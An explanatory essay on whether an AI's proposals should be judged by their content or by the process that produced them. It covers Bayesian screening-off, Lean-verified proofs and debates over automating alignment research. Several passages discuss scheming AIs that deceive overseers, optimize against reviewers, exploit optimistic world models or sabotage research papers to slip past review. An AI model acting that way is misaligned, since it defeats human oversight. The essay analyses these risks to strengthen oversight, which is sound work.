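# Judging an AI's Proposal by Its Content or by the Process That Produced It

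## Judging a proposal by its content and by its origin

A person can judge a plan, a proof, a computer program or a piece of advice by examining its content, for example by following the reasoning, running the program or redoing the sums. They can also judge it by its origin, meaning who or what made it, by what steps, with what aims and with what track record. Most everyday judgements draw on both. The balance between them has become a practical matter in artificial intelligence because AI systems now produce proofs, software, research and moral advice that recipients often cannot examine in full. Recipients have to decide how far a proposal's origin should change their trust in it, and when they can ignore its origin.

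Suppose two hospitals receive the same two-hundred-line program, which calculates drug doses from a patient's weight and kidney function. The first hospital gets it from an engineer who has looked after its dosing software for ten years. The second gets it from an AI system whose developer trained it by rewarding whatever its reviewers approved. The program is just as correct, or incorrect, in one hospital as in the other, but the hospitals have different grounds for trusting it. Reviewers at each hospital read the code for an afternoon and find nothing wrong. The first hospital knows that the engineer's mistakes are mostly of a kind that an afternoon's reading turns up, while the second knows nothing comparable about the AI. The same text can therefore deserve different degrees of trust from two judges (a judge being whoever decides whether to accept a proposal), and the difference lies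 entirely in what each can infer about the part of the text that the review did not settle.

### Outputs and processes

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a process P that produces an output O, and a judge who wants to know whether O has a property X. In his example, some professors write a textbook on string theory, and the judge wants to know whether it is broadly accurate and up to date. An evaluation is output-focused to the extent that it looks at O, for example by reading the book and trying to understand its claims. It is process-focused to the extent that it looks at P, for example by asking about the professors' reputations and the peer review. Carlsmith writes about alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend, but the distinction is not specific to that field.

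The words "to the extent" matter because the two kinds of evaluation overlap. Carlsmith describes a police investigator who hears Bob's alibi for the night of a murder. The investigator believes it partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because the investigator assumes Bob could not invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same story would be much weaker evidence. In Carlsmith's second example, an employer checks an employee's code. The check may catch every innocent mistake and still miss a bug that the employee has deliberately hidden, but it remains a good check if the employer has reason to think the employee is hiding nothing. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that a case of pure output-focused evaluation, which would hold with equal force whatever had produced the output, is hard to find even in theory.

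When a scientist reads a colleague's draft, she usually has good evidence that he was trying to get the answer right, though she rarely notices how much she relies on it. Given that evidence, her reading is thorough enough. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to come by with AIs. If so, reading an AI's draft just as carefully would leave her with more doubt about whether the answer is right.

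Nate Soares, who also works on AI safety, asks what could justify being confident, just before launching a powerful AI, that the launch will go well. He sorts the possible answers into three groups. First, people may have reviewed the output. In this case the AI only produces plans, and they have read the plan and are so sure of it that doubts about the AI's aims could not make a difference. Second, they may understand the AI's thinking. They do not know exactly what it will do, but they know which possibilities it searched, how it settled on a plan, and that it never considered anything harmful. Third, they may rely on precedent, having run the AI on many similar tasks and corrected the faults that came up.

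In Carlsmith's terms, review of the plan is output-focused, while understanding and precedent are process-focused. But precedent depends partly on review, because a record of a hundred successes consists of outputs that somebody judged to be successes. If the judge could not tell good outputs from bad ones, the record mostly shows that the AI is good at satisfying the judge.

### The case for ignoring the source

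An old objection to judging proposals by their origin is that it commits what logicians call the "genetic fallacy", the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from, when its origin has no bearing on whether it is true. A theorem that came to somebody in a dream is as true as one that took ten years' work, provided that the proof holds. But a claim's origin sometimes does have a bearing on whether it is true, and it is hard to say when.

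Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, gave an answer in terms of probability in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a man called Arthur who hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Neither gives any reasons, so Arthur sensibly believes Barry and doubts Charles. If Arthur then asks both for a full technical case with references, and the two cases are equally good and the references check out, Barry's fame gives Arthur very little further reason to favor his claim. But if two people with equal credentials offer a strong argument and a weak one, learning about their credentials does not reduce the difference in strength between the arguments.

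Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with the example of a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs during 10% of the night, and when it is on, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so it gives no further information once the state of the sprinkler is known. In technical terms, the sprinkler "screens off" the night. In general, fact A screens off fact B when B tells someone who already knows A nothing more about the question.

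Yudkowsky draws the same chain for experts. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments produce belief among experts:

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

A judge who sees only the expert's belief can reason backwards along the chain. A judge who sees the argument itself has no need to, and in symbols

P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument).

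Yudkowsky states two conditions for the equation. Arthur has to be able to follow the argument, since otherwise he hears only impressive noises, and the argument has to include every step and all of its support. Yudkowsky concedes that neither condition holds perfectly in practice. A good authority is more likely to know of counter-evidence that the argument omits, and the strength of a step may depend on intuitions that took the expert thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading theorist of the subject, than to the same statement from himself. He also mentions finding an error in one of Jaynes's books, where the algebra settled the matter regardless of Jaynes's standing.

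### The case for asking who chose the evidence

Geologists usually come to believe things because of arguments, while advocates look for arguments that support what they want others to believe. Yudkowsky had already written about advocates a few months earlier. *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs help identify the right box. For instance, boxes with diamonds more often carry a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out every sign that favours A.

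Yudkowsky argues that the conclusion's value as evidence was fixed once the arguer wrote it down. Nothing he later writes above it can make it a better guide to the boxes, because the bidding determined it, and so it reflects who had more money to spend. Yudkowsky contrasts him with a curious inquirer who lists all the signs on both boxes, works out the probabilities, and ends with an 85% chance for box B. Her conclusion carries information about the diamond because different signs would have led her to a different conclusion.

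The signs on the arguer's sheet are still real, so a judge who hears of a blue stamp learns something. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky works out how much. He imagines a coin whose chance of heads is either two in three or one in three, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky concludes that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, and simple arithmetic confirms this.

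- If the speaker settled on those three flips in advance and would have reported tails just as readily, each head doubles the odds, and the probability is 89%.
- If the speaker picks out three heads at random whenever the ten flips contain at least three, either coin will usually supply them, and the probability is only 59%.
- If the speaker reports every head and never a tail, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%.

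The report is true and worded the same way in each case. A judge who updates only on "three flips came up heads" leaves out some of what she knows. She has to update on the fact that this speaker, who picks statements in this way, made this statement. Yudkowsky finds the same structure in the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens an empty door and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Whether switching improves the contestant's chances depends on the host's rule for opening doors, and people get the answer wrong when they consider only that the opened door had nothing behind it.

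Both essays warn against dismissing arguments too readily because of their origin. "My opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument that can be used against any unwelcome conclusion, and Yudkowsky remarks that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. A user called gRR objected in *Against the Bottom Line* that people always have a conclusion in mind when they argue, and a commenter there added that a mathematical proof is no less correct because somebody set out to find it. That seems right, and it is consistent with the coin example, because unreported tails can change what we should believe about a coin, but a proof leaves out nothing that could change its conclusion. Another commenter pointed out that if Bob is known to be looking for a proof of X and finds none, his audience should believe X less than before. As long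 as his audience knows what he is doing, Bob cannot ensure that his efforts raise belief in X regardless of the facts, even though he can choose what to show.

Yudkowsky, replying to comments on his own essay, described how a listener's belief should change while an advocate is speaking. It should start at one half, rise with each good point, and drop sharply at the word "therefore", because the listener then learns that no more points are coming. Gwern makes a related statistical argument in *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*. When a listener allows for the arguments that a one-sided source has held back, a weak argument from that source can rationally move the listener away from its conclusion.

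Economists have studied such situations since the early 1980s as "persuasion games", in which a seller can show a buyer verifiable information but chooses how much to show. Paul Milgrom (2008) introduces the subject in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* with a furnace salesman who produces a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. The classic result is that customers can learn everything the sellers know, even if no seller cares about informing them. Suppose that furnaces come in five grades, where grade five is the best, and that each salesman knows his furnace's grade and can prove it for free but cannot forge a proof. A salesman with a grade five furnace will prove it. Customers then take silence to mean grade four at best, so a salesman with grade four gains by proving that, and so on down the scale until only a salesman with the worst grade has any reason to keep quiet.

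The result depends on customers knowing both which choice the salesman wants them to make and that he has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) examines what happens when they don't know whether he has it. In that case, some information always stays hidden. Suppose half of all products are good and the seller's test is inconclusive one time in five. A seller whose test came out badly can stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive. A silent seller then has a good product one time in six, whereas in the furnace market customers would have concluded from his silence that the product was bad. Customers may also not know which choice he wants them to make. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called Kingreaper objected that a clever arguer whose employer is secret could deliberately argue badly for the box he wants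 people to reject.

A judge who receives a proposal from an AI may know neither what the AI has learned about the flaws in its plan nor what the AI is aiming at. In that case, she can rely only partly on the reassuring argument about furnaces.

How does all this fit with the claim that argument screens off authority? The geologist in Yudkowsky's chain stands at the end of it, and forms a belief after the arguments have come in. An advocate stands at the beginning. Two separate things can now make a text convincing, the truth of its conclusion and the skill of its author:

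truth → convincing text ← author's skill at convincing

Yudkowsky's essay on screening off illustrates the rule for this structure with two dice. An observer can't infer anything about the second die from the first until she knows that they add up to seven, at which point a six on the first means a one on the second. Similarly, an author's talent for persuasion is no evidence about whether a claim is true until the judge has read the text and found it convincing. Talent then becomes relevant because it is a rival explanation of why the text convinced her. Reading the argument therefore makes the author less relevant in the geologist's case but more relevant in the advocate's.

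### What a passed review is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns these considerations into a formula. Let a judge review a proposal and either pass it or reject it. The odds that a proposal is good, once it has passed, are

odds(good | pass, source) = odds(good | source) × P(pass | good, source) / P(pass | bad, source).

A proposal's origin affects two terms on the right. The first is the source's base rate, or how many good proposals it produces for each bad one before anyone reviews them. The fraction after it measures the review, but also depends on the source, because some sources' bad proposals get past a reviewer far more often than others'.

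Some invented numbers show how much a proposal's source can affect a judge's confidence in it after review. If a source produces 100 proposals, 50 of them good, and the review passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad, then 45 good proposals and 5 bad ones pass. The judge can be 90% confident in any proposal that passed. If another source is equally good at the work but skilled at pleasing this reviewer, so that 80% of its bad proposals pass, then 45 good proposals and 40 bad ones pass. The judge can now be only 53% confident in a proposal that passed, barely more than the 50% possible without reading anything. If the review again passes 10% of bad proposals, but only 10 of the source's 100 proposals are good, then 9 good proposals and 9 bad ones pass, and the judge can be only 50% confident in each.

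| Good proposals from this source | Bad proposals that pass | Confidence after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 53% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| any share above zero | 0% | 100% |

(In every row the review passes 90% of good proposals.)

The last three rows show that origin matters less as the review lets fewer bad proposals through. If one bad proposal in ten gets through, an approved proposal is forty percentage points more likely to be good when it comes from a source whose work is good half the time than from one whose work is good a tenth of the time. If one in a hundred gets through, the difference is eight points. If none can get through, there is no difference, and the judge can ignore where the proposal came from. Screening off is therefore a matter of degree. How reliably a reviewer can catch bad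 proposals varies a great deal. Carlsmith thinks that some fields of research are much easier to check than others, and Soares doubts that people can reliably review the most ambitious plans at all.

Yudkowsky's equation is consistent with the formula even though it has no term for the source's base rate. He conditions on a full understanding of the argument, while the formula conditions on a reviewer's verdict, which contains much less information. An expert's record is still evidence about whatever the reviewer overlooked.

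The pass rate for bad proposals is the more likely of the two quantities to mislead, because the judge normally estimates it from experience with other sources. A software team may have found over many years that its code review misses one serious bug in ten. But the people who wrote those bugs were trying to avoid them, so the rate may not hold for a scheming AI, which deliberately misleads its overseers to pursue its own aims.

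A source can also spoil the figure without any ill will. Suppose it has a good model of the reviewer and quietly discards every draft that the model predicts she would reject. If each bad draft independently has a 10% chance of getting past her, a source that writes fifteen bad drafts has a 79% chance of producing at least one that passes. Selection alone therefore accounts for almost all of the difference between the first and second rows of the table. Searching for whatever a judge will rate highly, whether or not it is good, is known as optimizing against the judge, and training an AI on its reviewers' approval is one way of doing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even AIs that are not scheming could produce compelling but badly misleading assessments of safety.

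### When the process is part of what people want

So far the process has mattered as evidence of the output's quality, but in some cases it matters in its own right. Suppose a court convicts a man of a robbery he committed, but the judge refused to hear his defence. The verdict is accurate, yet most people would say it should not stand, even after seeing a film of the robbery. Or take two contracts for the sale of a house, with the same terms and the same signature, where one owner signed freely and the other signed under threat. Only the freely signed contract binds, and nobody could tell which one that is by comparing the documents.

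In Carlsmith's notation, the property X in these examples is partly a fact about P. A proper conviction is one that a fair trial produced, and consent is an agreement that nobody extracted by force. Someone who looks only at the output therefore cannot judge cases in the last row of the table, because an acceptable and an unacceptable instance can be the same text. Neither closer reading nor a more capable reviewer solves this problem.

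A thought experiment separates the two reasons for caring about a process. Suppose an infallible oracle tells the judge whether the output is correct in every respect that its content settles. If she then stops caring where the output came from, its origin mattered to her only as evidence. The hospital would stop caring who wrote the dosing program once it knew the doses were right, since that makes no difference to the patients, but the convicted man's lawyer would still care where the output in his client's case came from.

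Many procedures both improve decisions and give people something they are owed, so the two purposes are easy to confuse. Hearing the defence catches errors, and a court also owes the defendant a hearing. If an AI could tell the guilty from the innocent more accurately than any jury, a trial would no longer be needed to catch errors, but the court would still owe the defendant a hearing.

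## A mathematical proof that a machine has checked

A judge can ignore where a proposal came from if no bad proposal can get past the review. Computer-checked mathematical proofs come closer to this than anything else AI systems produce. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the spacing of the prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of code instead of a paper, and nobody has read all of it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software he wrote the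 proof in, declared "full confidence" in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). None of the reasons they gave concerned Alpöge's reputation or Claude's.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. An author first writes the statement to be proved, using definitions that Lean already has or that the author adds. The author then writes a proof, usually with many shortcuts, such as an instruction to simplify an equation. A large part of Lean called the elaborator expands the shortcuts into a proof object, which spells out every step. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof object and accepts or rejects it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor who knows nothing about the business and only checks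 whether the accounts add up.

A very small theorem shows what the kernel does. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, and each further number is the successor of the one before, written S(n). Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). To check a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel applies the rules until none is left to apply:

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

If somebody submits the same proof for 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel gets four successors on the left and five on the right, and rejects it. The kernel checks logical steps in a similar way. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and the kernel rejects the step if the author applies that function to a proof of something else.

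A correct kernel rejects any faulty step, even if the elaborator has bugs, and whether the author is a famous professor, a crank or an AI with aims of its own. This is because the kernel checks only the proof object and applies the same rules to every proof.

George Necula used the same arrangement for software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Suppose an operating system lets outsiders install packet filters, small programs that select which network messages a user receives. A careless or hostile filter could read private data or crash the machine, so the operating system publishes a safety policy. The policy might, for instance, let a filter read only the message in front of it and write only to its own patch of memory. The operating system computes a logical formula from the filter's code, and if the formula is true, the filter obeys the policy. The supplier must attach a proof of the formula,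 which a small checker verifies once, before the filter runs. If somebody tampers with the filter on the way, the machine refuses it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered filter still obeys the policy.

The recipient can confirm that a program meets the policy without knowing anything about its supplier. The proof covers only that policy, so a filter with a valid proof could still discard every message the user wanted.

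### What a judge still has to trust

The kernel is also a program, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. The usual remedy is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, did this on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a kernel called nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported proof when he last updated his page that evening, but the Lean and Mathlib communities listed it among the successful checkers the next day. They add that con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set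 theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This addresses the risk of a flaw in Lean's logic, which extra kernels alone would not catch because every faithful kernel would reproduce it.

A judge also has to trust the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, even one that asserts the theorem to be proved, and the kernel will then accept the theorem. The word "sorry" has a similar effect because it makes Lean treat a missing proof as if it were there. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, therefore requires a proof to use only Lean's standard axioms. Sutherland's audit found only the three standard axioms in Alpöge's proof.

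The remaining thing to trust is the match between the formal statement and the claim people have in mind, and here a kernel gives no help at all. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Somebody might formalize it like this:

for every even n > 2, there are p and q such that (p is prime → (q is prime → p + q = n))

The formula looks about right, but its arrows mean "implies" where the conjecture needs "and". It therefore requires only two numbers that would add up to n if they were both prime. The numbers 4 and 4 work for every n, because 4 is not prime and the condition never applies. Any kernel will accept the one-line proof, but it proves nothing about Goldbach's conjecture. Definitions can mislead in the same way. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a full Lean formalization of an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without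 sorry". Five minutes later, another user quoted a line of the code whose comment labelled it a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. A theorem about a placeholder need not hold for the zeta function itself.

For Alpöge's proof, people could settle the match by reading very little. Riemann's hypothesis concerns the complex numbers at which the zeta function ζ equals zero, and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states it in one line. For every complex number s,

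if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The clause about 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, while every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Stoll described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so neither he nor Claude could have tailored it to suit their proof. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. An altered library could have given "zeta function" another meaning, but Sutherland confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files he used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

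Much of this work concerns origin. The reviewers took care to establish who had written the one line, the library it depends on and the checkers, though they didn't need to know who had written the 17 million lines. They also guarded against a malicious author. Lean source files can contain code that runs on the reader's machine, so the reviewers ran the kernels on an inert export of the proof.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that helped find the proof. This is little reason for suspicion, because he published the files and commands for repeating the checks, and dozens of other people reported compiling the code and getting the same export.

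### Checked and unchecked mathematics from AI

Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They claimed that a smoothly moving fluid can "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations becomes infinite in a finite time, even when no outside force pushes it. But they had not yet released a file of numerical data that readers need to check a key step. Both of the claims Alpöge announced that day were AI-assisted. His other claim had a certificate within a day, but late in November nobody outside the team had checked the Navier–Stokes claim.

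OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, contains both kinds of work. The company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI says that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. It promises to fix errors quickly and keeps earlier versions public.

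If a result has a valid Lean proof of the right statement, it doesn't matter how many other problems the model failed to solve, but a judge should want to know this for a result without one. If, on one problem in fifty, the model writes a wrong argument that looks right to whoever selects the manuscripts, the 4,000 problems would produce 80 such arguments. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind their results, all of which are facts about the process. OpenAI disclosed some of this, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company withheld the prompts and the model's name, and that the group had not endorsed the findings.

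Corrections began within a day. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error came to light in one proof, and it revised fourteen more. The withdrawals explain why Techno-Science counts 719. A kernel would have rejected the faulty step at once. Without one, someone with the right expertise has to read the argument, and there are far more manuscripts than such readers. Many of the most striking claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science, had no independent confirmation when OpenAI published them. One of them, that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8, has since been confirmed by Alpöge's proof, because it follows immediately from the Riemann hypothesis. The manuscript's own argument could still be wrong.

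OpenAI published its best-known result on September 8, before the release. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a fluid can blow up, both in writing and in Lean. Unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's fluid, this one has an outside force acting on it, which the official prize problem allows. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that members of the Lean community had run the proof through checkers they had built themselves and it had passed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said that the problem had "apparently been settled", though its rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians.

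Then a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the two do not correspond. Hansen still thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem has still been proved, but the kernels have never checked the paper's argument. Mathematicians who study the paper to learn why fluids blow up would then have to treat it like any other unformalized manuscript.

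A committee of five physicists divided the work more explicitly when OpenAI claimed part of another prize problem. OpenAI's model had written a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, is mathematically well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists were satisfied after checking that the formal statement in about a million lines of Lean matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

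Checking a proof by machine does not establish who deserves credit for it. A kernel would accept a plagiarized proof as well as an original one, because the difference is in how they were produced. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them.

### Proofs about actions in the world

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues think a machine could check an AI's plans in much the same way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect their surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world the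 model describes, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

The dosing program from the previous section shows how much depends on the model. Let each dose raise the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood by 10 mg per litre, let the patient take one every eight hours, and let anything above 15 be dangerous. The world model contains the assumption that the body removes half of the drug every four hours. A quarter is then left when the next dose arrives, and the peak concentration levels off at

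10 / (1 − 1/4) = 13.3 mg per litre.

The verifier can prove that the dose is safe. But in a patient whose weak kidneys take eight hours to remove half of the drug, the peak concentration rises to 10 / (1 − 1/2) = 20, which poisons the patient even though the proof is still valid. The specification can also fail, for example by omitting that the drug damages the liver at concentrations below 15.

Andrew Dickson makes the general objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and for the dangers people worry about most, such as an AI helping someone make a pathogen, nobody has a model of the relevant biology and human behaviour that is anywhere near precise enough. Mathematicians can check whether Lean's "zeta function" is the zeta function by comparing definitions, but only observation can show whether a formula matches a patient's kidneys.

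The supplier's aims can also matter again. A tired engineer would pick a dose where the model is wrong only by bad luck. An AI that searches millions of plans for the one with the best predicted results will tend to find the places where the model is too optimistic, since plans look best there. An AI with harmful aims could search for those places deliberately.

Proponents reply that an inexact model can still be useful if its errors are on the cautious side. In the example, the model could allow any half-life from three to eight hours and require the proof to hold for all of them. The verifier would then reject the original dose and accept one that adds 7.5 mg per litre, which peaks at exactly 15 in the slowest patient. However, a patient with a four-hour half-life now peaks at 10 and may get too little of the drug. The range also has to be right, because if another medicine stretches somebody's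 half-life to twelve hours, the peak is about 20 again. Proponents would therefore add a monitor that measures the drug in the blood and switches to a safe fallback when the readings fall outside what the model allows. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a related approach, in which the system keeps many hypotheses about the world and judges each action by a cautious hypothesis that the data still make plausible. The resulting bound on harm holds only if the true hypothesis is among those the system considers.

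They also point out that testing, the main alternative, covers only the situations somebody thought to test, and that engineers already rely on explicit models with safety margins for bridges and aircraft. I think this argument is persuasive for a drug pump, where doctors know the quantities that matter and can measure them. The approach also lets experts spend years reviewing one world model and one specification instead of judging every new plan, much as number theorists vetted one line of Mathlib. But a model of an economy or an epidemic would be far longer than a line, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect AIs to help write such models. The judge would then need some way to evaluate the model the AI had helped write, because a kernel can't do that.

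## A research proposal written by an AI

Most research has nothing like Lean's kernel to accept or reject it. Suppose an AI writes a six-page proposal for a new way to train chatbots out of flattery, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The AI explains why chatbots flatter, describes a change to their training, and predicts that the change will halve the problem. A reviewer can confirm in an afternoon that the cited papers exist and that the statistics are right, but somebody has to train a chatbot with the method to learn whether it works. If the AI also claims that the method will keep working in systems far more capable than today's, no experiment anybody can run now will settle that claim.

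### Leike's plan

The question is pressing in alignment research because some leading figures in the field want AIs to do most of the research. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, defended the approach of OpenAI, where he led the alignment team. The company would train models on people's feedback, use AIs to help people evaluate AI work, and eventually have AIs do alignment research themselves. Leike wanted to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a system just good enough to help find better techniques. He did not expect his team to solve the alignment problem once and for all. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to pursue the idea. According to the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), the team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI, starting by building a trustworthy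 AI researcher of roughly human ability.

Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP as AI labour that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence would qualify. He also worries that humans will probably run out of time if AIs speed up the work of making AI more capable while humans, who are slow and scarce, do all the work of making it safe.

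The plan requires people to recognise good research that they did not produce. Leike thinks they can, because evaluating something is generally easier than generating it.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Many everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Leike's example is a programming bug. Reading ten thousand lines of code to find one takes about 83 hours at half a minute a line. If somebody reports that the program crashes when a user leaves the date blank, a reviewer can try it and know within a minute.

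One crash is enough to prove that a program has a bug, but proving that it has none takes more than any single observation. A judge who accepts a research proposal relies on it having no serious flaws. An AI critic helps her check this only if it would have found and reported any that existed.

Suppose that 50 of 100 proposals have a fatal flaw, and that a reviewer working alone spots 40% of the flaws. She passes all 50 sound proposals and 30 flawed ones, so a proposal that passes is 63% likely to be sound. An AI critic then points out 80% of the flaws she missed, and she confirms each of them and dismisses every false alarm. Only 6 flawed proposals now pass, and her confidence can rise to 89%. But a critic that misses the same kinds of flaws as the AI that wrote the proposals might point out only 10% of what she missed. Then 27 flawed proposals would pass, and she should be only 65% confident.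 With either critic, every flaw she confirms is real. The poor critic reports fewer flaws, but so would a good critic reading better proposals. To tell them apart, she could test the process that produces the criticism by planting flaws in sound proposals and counting how many each critic finds.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people overestimate how often checking a solution is easier than finding one. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), one of his essays, is about plans like Leike's. Elsewhere he traces the common intuition to P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. It implies that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but has no quick way to find one. Wentworth points out that the conjecture concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it supports a much less impressive claim, that checking is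 easier than solving among those problems.

His counterexample is a request for a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops instead of running forever. Such a program is easy to write, and one that prints the number 1 and stops is enough. But no program can determine, for every program it is given, whether that program halts. Suppose a program H could. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "doesn't halt". Either output would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

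One reader objected that Leike's plan requires judging only the program in hand, not arbitrary programs, so the example matters only if writing a halting program could be easier than confirming that it halts. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, makes a similar point. If he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he can send it back and ask for another. He compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

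By Christiano's answer, an AI doing research must either make its work easy to check or redo it. That seems reasonable for the flattery proposal, because the AI can supply code that a laboratory can run. It is less clear what the AI could supply for a claim about systems that nobody has built. If no version is easy to check, a reviewer who keeps sending the work back may end up with whichever version feels clearest to her.

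Wentworth replies that checking becomes hard when the checker must handle any possible input, as when an adversary chooses it. He says it is easier to write secure software than to verify that someone else's is secure. In his view, reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one resulted in a death sentence, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano answers that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. He thinks delegating work to AIs requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad piece of work.

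Whether a meaningful chance of catching sabotage is enough depends on how much damage one paper can do. If a reviewer catches 30% of sabotaged papers, an AI that submits ten of them has a 97% chance of being caught at least once, and the reviewer can then stop trusting its other papers. But the first sabotaged paper has a 70% chance of getting through. If a company relies on that paper to train a dangerous system, the damage may be done before the reviewer sees the other nine.

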